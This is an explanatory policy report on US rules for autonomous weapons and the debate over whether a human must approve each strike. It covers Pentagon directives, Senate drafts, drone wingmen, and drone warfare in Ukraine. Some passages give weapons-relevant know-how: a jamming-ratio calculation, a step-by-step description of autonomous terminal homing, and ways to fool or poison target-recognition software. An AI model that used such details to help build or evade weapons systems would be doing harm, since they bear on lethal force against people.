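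If "in the loop" means that a weapon cannot fire until a person approves the shot, the official is wrong. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can fire without that approval, and the Phalanx has been able to do so since 1980. But the official may have meant only that a person always authorises the mission, which fits the same statement's reference to humans being in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Horowitz accepts that someone is always responsible in that sense. However, the claim then applies to almost any weapon, including a minefield, so it doesn't establish that a person picks the targets.

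Horowitz would rather stop using the loop terms for these weapons because he thinks they suggest constant supervision, which even many conventional weapons do not have. He gives the same reason for the US government's opposition to "meaningful human control", the stricter standard that many states and campaign groups want in international law. He also recalls a senior Air Force official using that phrase anyway, which shows how loosely people inside the Pentagon talk about the subject.

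Horowitz illustrates the human-judgment standard with a future version of the uncrewed wingmen that the Air Force is now testing. A commander authorises a group of them to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. The aircraft fly out, identify the bombers and launch missiles without further human approval. They would be autonomous under the directive, because "enemy bombers" is a class of target, and they would need both senior approvals. But the directive would not forbid them, and the commander who sent them would be accountable. Horowitz considers an autonomous tank a harder case, because it would meet far more varied situations and targets. He thinks it would probably need a lot of human oversight unless AI improved substantially.

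His proposal would make compliance harder to check. An investigator can use a log to check whether a human approved each missile launch, as a rule might require. It is much harder to check whether the commander of the wingmen exercised appropriate judgment an hour before the launch. The loop terms still work well for a single step such as releasing a weapon.

Horowitz also argues that the misreading has held the military back. He says that many people inside the Pentagon thought the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and that fear of bureaucracy still discourages work on them. If he is right, misunderstanding of the policy did more to keep people in control than its actual requirements did. But he has an interest in this argument, since his office wrote the current version and he wants the military to adopt autonomy faster. He also does not name a weapon that the military abandoned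 because of the misreading. And the Air Force was uneasy about LOCAAS, a miniature munition that hunted for vehicles, years before the directive. The misreading may have given officers a respectable reason for the reluctance they already felt.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them.

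### The CIA, Britain and NATO

The 2023 directive applies only to organisations within the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which ran its own campaign of drone strikes in Pakistan. If the CIA has equivalent rules on autonomous weapons, they are not public. This gap probably mattered little for the Predator, which could not select targets on its own, but it would matter if the CIA acquired a drone that could.

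British policy is similar, though its wording differs. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Earlier British military doctrine had reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's broader intent, a far stricter test than the American one. The Royal Navy's Phalanx guns were merely automated by that definition, although the Pentagon would call them autonomous. A British minister could therefore truthfully deny that Britain had autonomous weapons, even though it had used these guns for years.

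NATO's 2021 AI principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Like the Pentagon, the alliance chose wording that allows automatic defences and does not require a person to approve each shot.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the military's use of AI. NOTUS quotes its aim of "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". On 5 June President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year after that.

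NSPM-11 requires an update that respects the chain of command and fits the administration's wider AI policy, but it does not order the Pentagon to drop the human-judgment standard or the senior reviews. The wider policy requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could include the two-stage approval. But it also requires them to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" here means that someone can monitor a system and take corrective action. A strict reading of that definition would rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can overrule after launch.

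The order also bars AI suppliers from keeping the ability to disable or restrict a system that the military depends on, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. This protects the government's control over its suppliers but does not settle whether an operator or a machine selects the target.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected within a week. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) argued that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to more attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, in the hope that the country's government would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent this, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who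 was working on civilian harm.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 give some support to Gallego's warning about friendly fire, since the Army had relied on an automatic mode that its own psychologist had questioned. His argument about enemy deception is more speculative. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk, but gave no example of it happening. Still, an enemy who can fool a target-recognition program with a decoy might also learn to make it attack the wrong target, which could do the US more harm than losing one battle.

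Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that his office had written the directive to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), legal commentator Noah Tan called for updating definitions that people still disagree on, but not for completely rewriting them.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have finished one without releasing it, and NSPM-11 separately provides for a classified annex. The 2023 version remains in force unless Hegseth has replaced it. Knowing which version is in force is becoming more important because the Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets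 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The Senate's draft rules

A defense secretary can change a directive without asking Congress, so several senators tried to put its main rules into law. On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill. The draft's rules largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft also included Senator Mark Kelly's provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

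The senators were not trying to stop autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would require the following:

- Personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and commanders and operators keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force.
- Operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe.
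- The weapon keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon keeps the directive's review process and tests weapons in realistic conditions.
- The Pentagon records failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central database.
- Nobody uses AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft's requirement for supervision could go further than the directive, which allows unsupervised autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. Read literally, the draft would require at least a human on the loop, meaning an operator who can stop the weapon. A missile flying beyond radio range could not comply unless a timer that destroys it counts as a way to end its attack. The draft would still not require a human in the loop, because the operator would not have to approve targets.

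NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what human judgment would look like, while the Arms Control Association sees the list of features as an attempt to spell out the principle. Both descriptions are fair, because the draft specifies fairly precisely what the machine must allow a person to do, but not how much the person must know before using it. A reviewer could therefore approve a hundred targets without looking at them and still meet every technical requirement.

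The record-keeping rule may be the most useful of the new rules because it covers the logic behind a choice of target, which an ordinary log might omit. The database of near misses would also help testers, who otherwise learn mainly from the rare errors that kill people.

Writing these rules into law would make them harder to change. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could make a policy out of date within six months. It would be easier to keep the directive current through a yearly review than through an act of Congress. But this helps only if the people revising the policy want to keep its safeguards, and Gallego doubted that they did. Horowitz, who had few worries about the update, also thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

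Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft. The two chambers then had to agree on one text. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, appears to be that text, because it refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a negotiated bill. The committee's rules on human judgment are not among the sections listed under procurement or research, so if the negotiators kept them, they are in a later part of the bill. The procurement sections do limit how far the Air Force can reduce its fleet of Reapers.

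## What now makes constant human control harder to keep?

The Senate's draft would require that an operator be able to stop an autonomous weapon, but the operator can't do that if the radio link fails. Reaper crews could watch one man for hours in Afghanistan because their link worked, the Air Force had enough people for each aircraft, and the crews rarely had to decide within seconds. A well-equipped enemy could take away all of these advantages.

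### Why jamming works best near the target

Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan never seriously disrupted the American control links. Militants in Iraq recorded unencrypted video from Predators, but this didn't block the signal. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the link to a human operator the "one critical weakness" that today's drones share.

A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out the pilot's commands with noise on the same frequency. It can be cheap because it is usually much closer to the drone than the pilot is, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose a jammer stands beside the target, 10 km from the pilot, and is as powerful as the pilot's own transmitter. The strength of the noise relative to the commands depends on how far the drone still has to fly:

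- 5 km from the target: (5 ÷ 5)² = 1
- 1 km from the target: (9 ÷ 1)² = 81
- 200 metres from the target: (9.8 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 2,400

The pilot can hop between frequencies or use a better antenna, but a disadvantage of 2,400 to one is very hard to make up.

The drone also loses height as it attacks, so the curve of the Earth blocks its radio signal at a shorter distance. Over flat ground, an antenna on a 10-metre mast has a clear line to a drone flying at 100 metres from up to about 47 km away. When the drone is 2 metres up, that range falls to about 16 km, and trees and buildings usually make it much shorter. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose contact with the drone in the last few seconds, when steering matters most.

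### Homing without a pilot

Engineers on both sides in Ukraine have responded by automating those last seconds, which they call terminal guidance. A typical version works like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by video and marks an object on the screen, such as a truck.
2. Software on the drone stores what the truck looks like and finds it again in each new frame.
3. If the truck drifts to the left of the picture, the software steers left.
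4. If the link fails, the software keeps steering until the drone hits the truck.

Jammers also block GPS, so some drones find their way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Each successful match corrects the drone's estimate of its position, so errors don't keep growing with every mile as they did for the Lightning Bug over Vietnam. CSIS reports that navigation aids and automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine.

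With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and the drone flies the last stretch itself. By the Pentagon's definition such a drone is semi-autonomous, like many homing missiles. But the pilot loses the chance to change his mind during that stretch. A small drone at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside a targeted truck.

If the link fails before the crew has chosen a target during the flight, the drone can fly home on a stored route, as a Reaper does, or attack a building whose position the crew programmed before launch. Neither needs autonomy. But if the crew wants it to attack vehicles that have moved since it took off, the software has to pick them.

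Both armies also keep pilots in control despite jamming by flying drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, since a radio jammer can't affect a signal inside a cable. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it would be useless for a jet or a Reaper. Still, its success shows that armies can respond to jamming by protecting the pilot's link to the drone, as well as by building drones that don't need one.

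### What is known about the V2U

Russia's V2U is the drone most often cited as proof that machines already choose their own targets in Ukraine. Ukraine's military intelligence service, which examined the drone in 2025, said it had a small computer built around an Nvidia module and software that could search for and select targets. The service thought the V2U probably navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored images.

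That is good evidence of what the drone's makers wanted it to do, but wreckage can't show how often the software chose targets in combat or how often it chose correctly. The Ukrainian service also has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons that contain Western parts.

A CSIS paper is inconsistent about how autonomous Russia's V2U drone is. It calls the drone "fully autonomous" and later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", but it also says that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has only come closest. CSIS uses "end-to-end" to mean that a drone receives a goal and works out everything else: its route, its position without GPS, what the target is and how to hit it.

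The Pentagon's definition is much easier to meet. A drone that flies a route planned by people and then picks out and attacks a vehicle by itself would count as an autonomous weapon, and so would the much older Harpy. If the Ukrainian description is right, the V2U is new mainly because it looks for its targets with a camera. That requires distinguishing a military truck from a civilian van, whereas the Harpy only had to recognise a radar signal.

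### How many people does a drone need?

The Air Force's staffing suited a small number of valuable aircraft. Mindell's figure of more than 150 people for one round-the-clock patrol gives a total for 60 patrols, roughly the level the Air Force flew in the mid-2010s:

60 × 150 = 9,000 people

Those 9,000 people kept 60 aircraft watching at any one time. They included several shifts, so Mindell's figure isn't directly comparable with the crew for a single flight. If each person works 42 of the 168 hours in a week, it takes four people to fill one post all the time. About 38 people would then be at work on each patrol at any moment.

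A small drone in Ukraine needs far fewer people. CSIS says a team of three to six usually operates one first-person-view drone, a cheap aircraft that its pilot flies using video goggles and crashes into the target. The team includes the pilot, someone who watches the sensors and looks out for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

That is a great improvement on 38, but it still doesn't allow thousands of drones to attack at once:

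| Drones in the air together | People, at 3 to 6 per drone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30–60 |
| 1,000 | 3,000–6,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000–60,000 |

Each pilot also needs a video channel. A Predator patrol used at most 6.4 million bits per second. At that rate, 1,000 drones would need 6.4 billion bits per second over a battlefield where the enemy is jamming signals.

Needing a crew for each drone mainly limits how many can fly at once, because crews can fly an enormous number one after another. CSIS says Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If the figure is 300,000, or 10,000 a day, and each team flies ten a day, a thousand teams (3,000 to 6,000 people) could fly them all. One crew per drone is therefore workable in a long war of attrition, but not when a commander wants to overwhelm a fleet's defences within half an hour.

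Simple automation already removes the need for constant human control when the target can't move. The basic Shahed drone has no pilot and flies to coordinates that people entered before launch. That works for a target like a power station, but a tank will probably have moved by the time the drone arrives. In October 2025, according to CSIS, Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

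### Flying and approving scale differently

Automating the flying would remove the need for a pilot per drone, even if people still approved every target. The number of reviewers depends on how fast targets appear and how long each one takes to check:

reviewers needed = targets per minute × minutes per check

Suppose 1,000 drones each find one target during a 20-minute attack, an average of 50 targets a minute. The formula works if each check takes less time than the attack. If each check takes longer than the attack, no reviewer is free to check a second target during it, so every target needs its own reviewer.

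| Time spent on each target | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 25 |
| 5 minutes | 250 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 |

Thirty seconds might be enough to confirm that a picture shows a landing craft far from any civilian ship, but not to identify the people in three vehicles in Uruzgan, whom a crew misidentified after watching for hours. At an hour per target, the 1,000 drones would need 1,000 reviewers, as many as the pilots that automation had replaced. Large numbers therefore make flying every drone by hand unworkable, but they make human approval impractical only where targets are hard to identify, which is also where software is least reliable.

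Software may also take over deciding where each drone goes. Ukraine uses battlefield software called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. It now combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians, and helps keep friendly drones out of each other's way. CSIS expects this kind of software eventually to make decisions at every stage from detection to attack. Pilots could then still fly every drone by hand but have no part in choosing the targets, because the software would have assigned them.

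### When people are too slow

In a dogfight, the delay between seeing and acting makes remote control difficult. Two jets flying toward each other, each at 300 metres per second, close the gap by 600 metres every second. If the satellite loop takes two seconds, the enemy is 1,200 metres closer by the time the ground pilot's response reaches the drone. That delay is well over the one Thirtyacre thought would lose an even fight. A pilot in a nearby fighter could control the drone by direct radio with almost no delay, but he has his own aircraft to fly. Software on board the drone has no satellite delay and no other aircraft to fly.

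Pilots usually have more time to decide whether to fire a long-range missile. At the same closing speed, a pilot who detects an enemy 100 km away has 167 seconds before they meet. He must shoot well before then, but he may have a minute to think, at least as long as the Patriot crew had in 2003. The speed of air combat is a strong argument for letting software manoeuvre the aircraft, but a weaker one for letting it choose what to shoot.

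Defence against a swarm is harder, because speed and numbers combine. Suppose 50 attack drones come towards a base at 50 metres per second, and its radar detects them 5 km away:

- time until they arrive: 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 seconds
- time for one operator to approve each shot: 100 ÷ 50 = 2 seconds

An operator who approves a shot every two seconds has no time to check the targets. More operators would help a little, if someone could divide the targets between them in time. The practical alternative is for one person to declare everything in a block of air hostile and let the guns fire on it automatically while he watches. Ships' crews have used the Phalanx this way for decades. This method is much safer over open sea than above a busy airfield, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

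Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, that experts expected faster computers to "inevitably" reduce people to supervisors, especially against swarms. That seems right for swarm defence, but it doesn't follow for a drone hunting for one man in a town, because the crew can nearly always wait.

### Replicator and its successor

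In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, the Pentagon's first big attempt to get large numbers of drones. She wanted to field several thousand cheap, expendable and partly autonomous machines within two years to keep pace with China. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Bajak that the Pentagon's existing AI mostly helped people understand a battle and that none of it was "running around on its own".

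The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator in late 2025. It began with $225 million, according to CSIS, and the Pentagon then requested roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. That money has only been requested, but few programmes have tried to grow that fast. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in July 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth also created the post of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems.

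CSIS argues that buying drones is easier than connecting them. Each manufacturer supplies control software for its own products, and each service is building its own network. A unit with drones from five companies may need operators trained on five systems, so it would need more people than the automation in any one drone suggests. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll contrasted this with Ukraine, telling senators that its Delta system joins every drone and sensor into one network. In May 2026 the Army brought its contractors together at Fort Carson, Colorado, to make their systems exchange data. CSIS calls this a step in the right direction but only a patch.

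Keeping aircrew out of danger is another reason to buy drones. When Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the US used 155 aircraft in the operation to rescue the crew of two. A drone would have had no crew to rescue, whether it was remotely piloted or autonomous, so this is a reason to take pilots out of the aircraft but not to give up human control.

### What the uncrewed wingmen do by themselves

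The Air Force's main response is two jets it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, and the defence technology company Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. The Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026, wants to field the first before the end of the decade, and intends them mainly for air-to-air combat, according to *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026).

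Unlike the Predator, these aircraft came without a joystick and rudder pedals. An Anduril spokesperson told the defence publisher Janes that nobody was flying the YFQ-44A "behind the scenes with a stick and throttle". An operator presses a button to launch it. The aircraft then follows its plan, controls its own throttle and lands itself, while the operator stays "on the loop", watching the aircraft rather than flying it. Air Force Times reported that operators in an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base used a rugged laptop to load the plan, start the take-off and give the aircraft new tasks. A few maintainers with a couple of days' training got it ready to fly again.

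The YFQ-42A works in a similar way. It first flew in August 2025, and General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes push-button take-offs and landings within six months of that flight. On a later flight, an operator at a ground station sent it mission-level commands for more than four hours, according to Military Embedded Systems. One YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert, and the Air Force grounded the type for about a month before flights resumed in May 2026.

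Both manufacturers describe the flights as "semi-autonomous", meaning that software flies the aircraft under supervision. The term can be confusing because Directive 3000.09 uses it to refer to who selects the targets.

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A became the first of the wingmen to fire a live missile. Anduril's Mark Shushnar described the sequence in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). After the aircraft took off, its software received a track, a stream of data showing a target's position and heading. An operator ordered the aircraft to attack that target, and it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. A YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile over the Mojave Desert in November, this time from an internal weapons bay (Rogoway, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, 2026).

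The YFQ-44A's target was digital, so the July shot did not test whether the aircraft could recognise a real enemy. Uncrewed jets from Australia and Turkey had already fired missiles at real target drones in December 2025.

The rule on weapons is explicit. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons", and the decision to release one belongs only to a human operator. As of late 2026, the work is divided like this:

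| Task | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, take-off and landing | Does it | Presses the button and supervises |
| Flying the route | Controls course, height and throttle | Loads the plan and changes it |
| Manoeuvring in a fight | Carries out orders, so far in simulated combat | Gives the orders, from the ground or from an F-22 |
| Following a target | Takes in the target's track | Chooses which target to attack |
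| Deciding to fire | Nothing | All of it |
| Firing the missile | Runs the launch sequence | Sets its limits beforehand |

The last two rows differ less than they seem to. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the tests showed that the aircraft can carry out the launch sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". If those parameters specify one particular aircraft, the pilot has chosen the target. If they allowed any aircraft in a certain area for the next 20 minutes, the software would choose the target, and the wingman would be an autonomous weapon under the directive. The Air Force's rule appears to exclude this, but the hardware and most of the software would be the same.

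The Air Force also promises that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", which nobody can guarantee under jamming. Taken literally, the rule means that a drone wingman that loses contact must not begin a new attack, so an enemy could prevent one by jamming the drone instead of shooting it down. The Air Force has accepted that weakness for now, but the rule would be much harder to keep in a war in which many crewed fighters were lost while their drone wingmen flew home without having fired their weapons.

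The wingmen have not yet shown that one person can manage several aircraft. In the October 2026 test that D'Urso describes, an F-22 pilot acted as a "quarterback" for a single YFQ-44A. Nor will they provide numbers like Ukraine's. Air Force officials say each costs about a third as much as an F-35A, whose average price is around $83 million:

- price of one wingman: 83 ÷ 3 ≈ $28 million
- wingmen that $1 billion would buy: 1,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 36

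The Air Force requested nearly $1 billion to buy the jets in fiscal 2027, though some of that would go to things other than aircraft. A few dozen jets a year would ease the problem of speed in air combat but do little about the problem of mass.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth told Congress in April 2026 that he would soon announce a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would have sat beneath an existing command. On 30 September he instead announced a full command under a four-star officer, with powers like those of a military service, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the new command.

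The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it under Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who developed unmanned systems. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set these dates:

- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create career fields for robotics
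- **31 December 2026:** consult Congress about the powers the command needs
- **7 January 2027:** send President Trump a nominee for commander
- **1 October 2027:** begin operating

A new command of this rank needs legislation. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass it, so a delay might weaken the command without stopping it.

Despite its name, the command's approved mission is mostly about buying and sustaining cheap unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means that American weapons should cost less than whatever they destroy or force the enemy to use up. The mission doesn't specify who approves a strike, so a drone that waits for a human decision would fit it as well as one that doesn't, as long as it was cheap and needed few people.

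The new career fields may matter as much as the drones. Byrnes had complained that drone officers had far fewer commands to compete for than fighter officers. A four-star command would give officers who work with unmanned systems senior posts to rise to, and some would reach the highest ranks without ever having sat in a cockpit.

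## Should a human still approve every strike?

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, two days before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The argument since then has been about who decides to use force, and few of those involved object to software flying the aircraft. Under the kind of treaty Human Rights Watch wants, a drone could still take off, navigate and land by itself, as long as people controlled its attacks.

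### The case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch and its partners in the Stop Killer Robots campaign want a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force, banning some weapons and regulating others. In 2021, the ICRC proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limit the targets, area and duration of use for the rest. Those rules would let navies keep Phalanx guns that shoot at missiles but would ban drones that hunt individual fighters on their own.

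The main practical argument for human approval is civilian safety. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that machines cannot read the subtle clues to people's intentions, and that biased algorithms could do more harm to some groups, including people of colour and people with disabilities. The history of target recognition supports the point about intentions. But people misread those clues too, as the Predator crew in Uruzgan did when they took prayer as a sign that the travellers were Taliban. Engineers can also test a program for bias on thousands of pictures, which is much harder to do with a crew.

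Better software weakens the safety argument for human approval, but not the argument from dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, made the dignity argument in a 2013 report. He thought a person had to decide whether to use lethal force and feel the loss of each life, which a machine can't do.

If machines become more accurate than people, requiring human crews to decide on strikes would lead to more wrongful deaths. Suppose crews wrongly kill 10 civilians in every 100 strikes and a future machine would kill 5. Insisting on crews would then mean five more civilian deaths per 100 strikes. Someone who defends human control on grounds of dignity could reply that many people would also refuse to let software sentence prisoners without a judge, even if it made fewer mistakes than judges do.

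The third concern is escalation. In *Army of None*, Scharre compares it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones share index was briefly down about 9 per cent. Two rival navies' drones could escalate in a similar way if one mistook a turn for an attack and fired, and the other fired back a second later. People also escalate by mistake, but usually slowly enough for someone to telephone the other side. This is a good argument for human approval in a crisis, but a much weaker one once the two countries are at war.

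### Could a machine obey the law better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day behave better in battle than people. Soldiers get frightened, angry and tired, and they see what they expect to see. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot a driver who is slow to brake. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait until someone fires at it.

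Arkin had evidence that human troops set a low ethical standard. In a 2006 Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

He designed software called an "ethical governor", which checks every attack that a robot proposes:

1. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions based on the law of war, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
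2. It checks that the robot's orders actually call for this attack. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
3. It looks for the weapon and aiming point that should harm the fewest civilians, and blocks the attack if even the best choice would do too much harm.

One of Arkin's simulations was based on a 2006 event in which American forces watched a large group of Taliban through a drone's camera and held fire because the men were at a cemetery. The governor held fire too, but its inputs already identified the place as a cemetery and the men as Taliban. In a real war, most of the effort goes into establishing such facts, and a governor given the wrong ones could approve an attack it should have blocked.

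Arkin did not claim that the technology was ready, and he preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban. His argument applies less to a Reaper crew than to a soldier at a checkpoint, because the crew is already out of danger. The crew that misjudged the Uruzgan convoy was in Nevada, and its mistake came from seeing what it expected to see rather than from fear for its own lives. Arkin hoped to remove that source of error too.

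A military could get much of the benefit without removing the human. If the governor could block a crew's shot but never fire on its own, every attack would have to pass both checks. In the earlier example of a province with 10 hostile vehicles, a second independent check cut the number of harmless vehicles approved from about 100 to one. Arkin's software looks more useful as that second check than as a replacement for human approval.

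### Judgment without approving each shot

Scharre and Horowitz want a person to make an informed decision to use force, but they don't think that person must approve every shot. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well. Ships and aircraft are easier targets than individual people, because a machine would have to judge whether each person is a fighter.

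Scharre has put more weight on the risks. In a 2016 study quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for rules on AI, he wrote that autonomous weapons carry "a qualitatively different degree of risk" from similar weapons with a human in the loop. The difference is how much damage a fault can do before somebody stops it. If a semi-autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher, the operator may notice, and can at least refuse the next target. An autonomous weapon may keep firing until it runs out of missiles. A thousand crews would not all make the same mistake on the same day, but 1,000 drones running the same software would all share the fault.

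In the same study, Scharre thought that for many uses a military could keep a human in the loop without losing much time. People would only have to authorise the weapon's targets, not steer it. This is close to how the Air Force now operates its uncrewed wingmen.

The main weakness of the middle position is that a commander's judgment goes out of date during a long search. Tight limits on time and area reduce this problem. Horowitz would say that artillery has it too, but a shell lands within a minute or so, while a drone may search for hours.

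### Would waiting help Russia and China?

Others think it's too risky for the US to wait for human approval, or for better software. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* reports that Trump called off the signing of an earlier AI order because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

Horowitz expects American forces to have no reliable communications in a war in the western Pacific. If American drones had to wait for permission to strike and Chinese ones did not, China could stop the American ones with jammers, which are much cheaper than missiles. An American promise to require human approval would not bind China, and inspectors could hardly verify a Chinese promise, because the same drone may be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its software.

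But fielding a weapon first helps only if the weapon works. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a capable enemy would study the software and try to fool it. Researchers have used a few pieces of tape to make an image-recognition program read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An enemy might also tamper with the pictures used to train a program so that it misidentifies certain vehicles. People can often see through tricks that fool software, so removing people from the decision may give the enemy an advantage.

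The argument also applies to fewer strikes than its supporters imply. It holds in a fast war against an enemy who can jam communications, but not when a Reaper is circling over one man in a town.

### When approval is empty

Requiring approval achieves little if the approver has no real chance to refuse. A contributor to The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who must answer for AI target recommendations that they did not build and cannot fully audit, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported similar fears from a hearing in Washington that September.

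The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to direct artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people, according to a study cited by SecurityWeek. Helen Toner, who heads the Georgetown centre behind the study, says people still make the crucial decisions. But the smaller staff is some reason to worry. If far fewer people handle the same number of targets, each target probably gets less human attention, unless the work that disappeared was mostly clerical.

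More time would not help a reviewer who could check the target only against the information that produced it. The American strike on the school in Minab, Iran, may be an example. A reviewer who compared the target with the same outdated record of who used the building would have found a match. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI contributed to the error, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station.

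A person can also examine a target properly and still approve a strike that many people would condemn. *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'* (White and Schogol, 2026) recounts a Los Angeles Times report about an Israeli system that tracked a 62-year-old man in Lebanon. He had once fought for Hezbollah but now had an administrative job rebuilding a village. Human operators oversaw the drone strike that killed him. The software seems to have found the right man, so the dispute is about whether he was a lawful target.

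Campaigners respond to the emptiness objection by calling for stricter human control, while supporters of autonomy can argue that a meaningless approval step should be removed. Which side is right depends on the type of strike. If only 9 per cent of the vehicles that software flags are hostile, as in the province example, a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of them clearly isn't checking. In a tank battle where 99 per cent of the flagged vehicles are hostile, the same approval rate would be too strict.

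### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt.

The group says that people need about three seconds to gain a minimal understanding of a situation, and that they learn little more after about seven. Its main source is a 2017 study of drivers by Lu, Coster and de Winter. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but people were still getting better at judging the cars' relative speeds at 20 seconds. Five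 seconds was therefore not enough even for traffic, and telling a fighter from a civilian is much harder than remembering where a car was.

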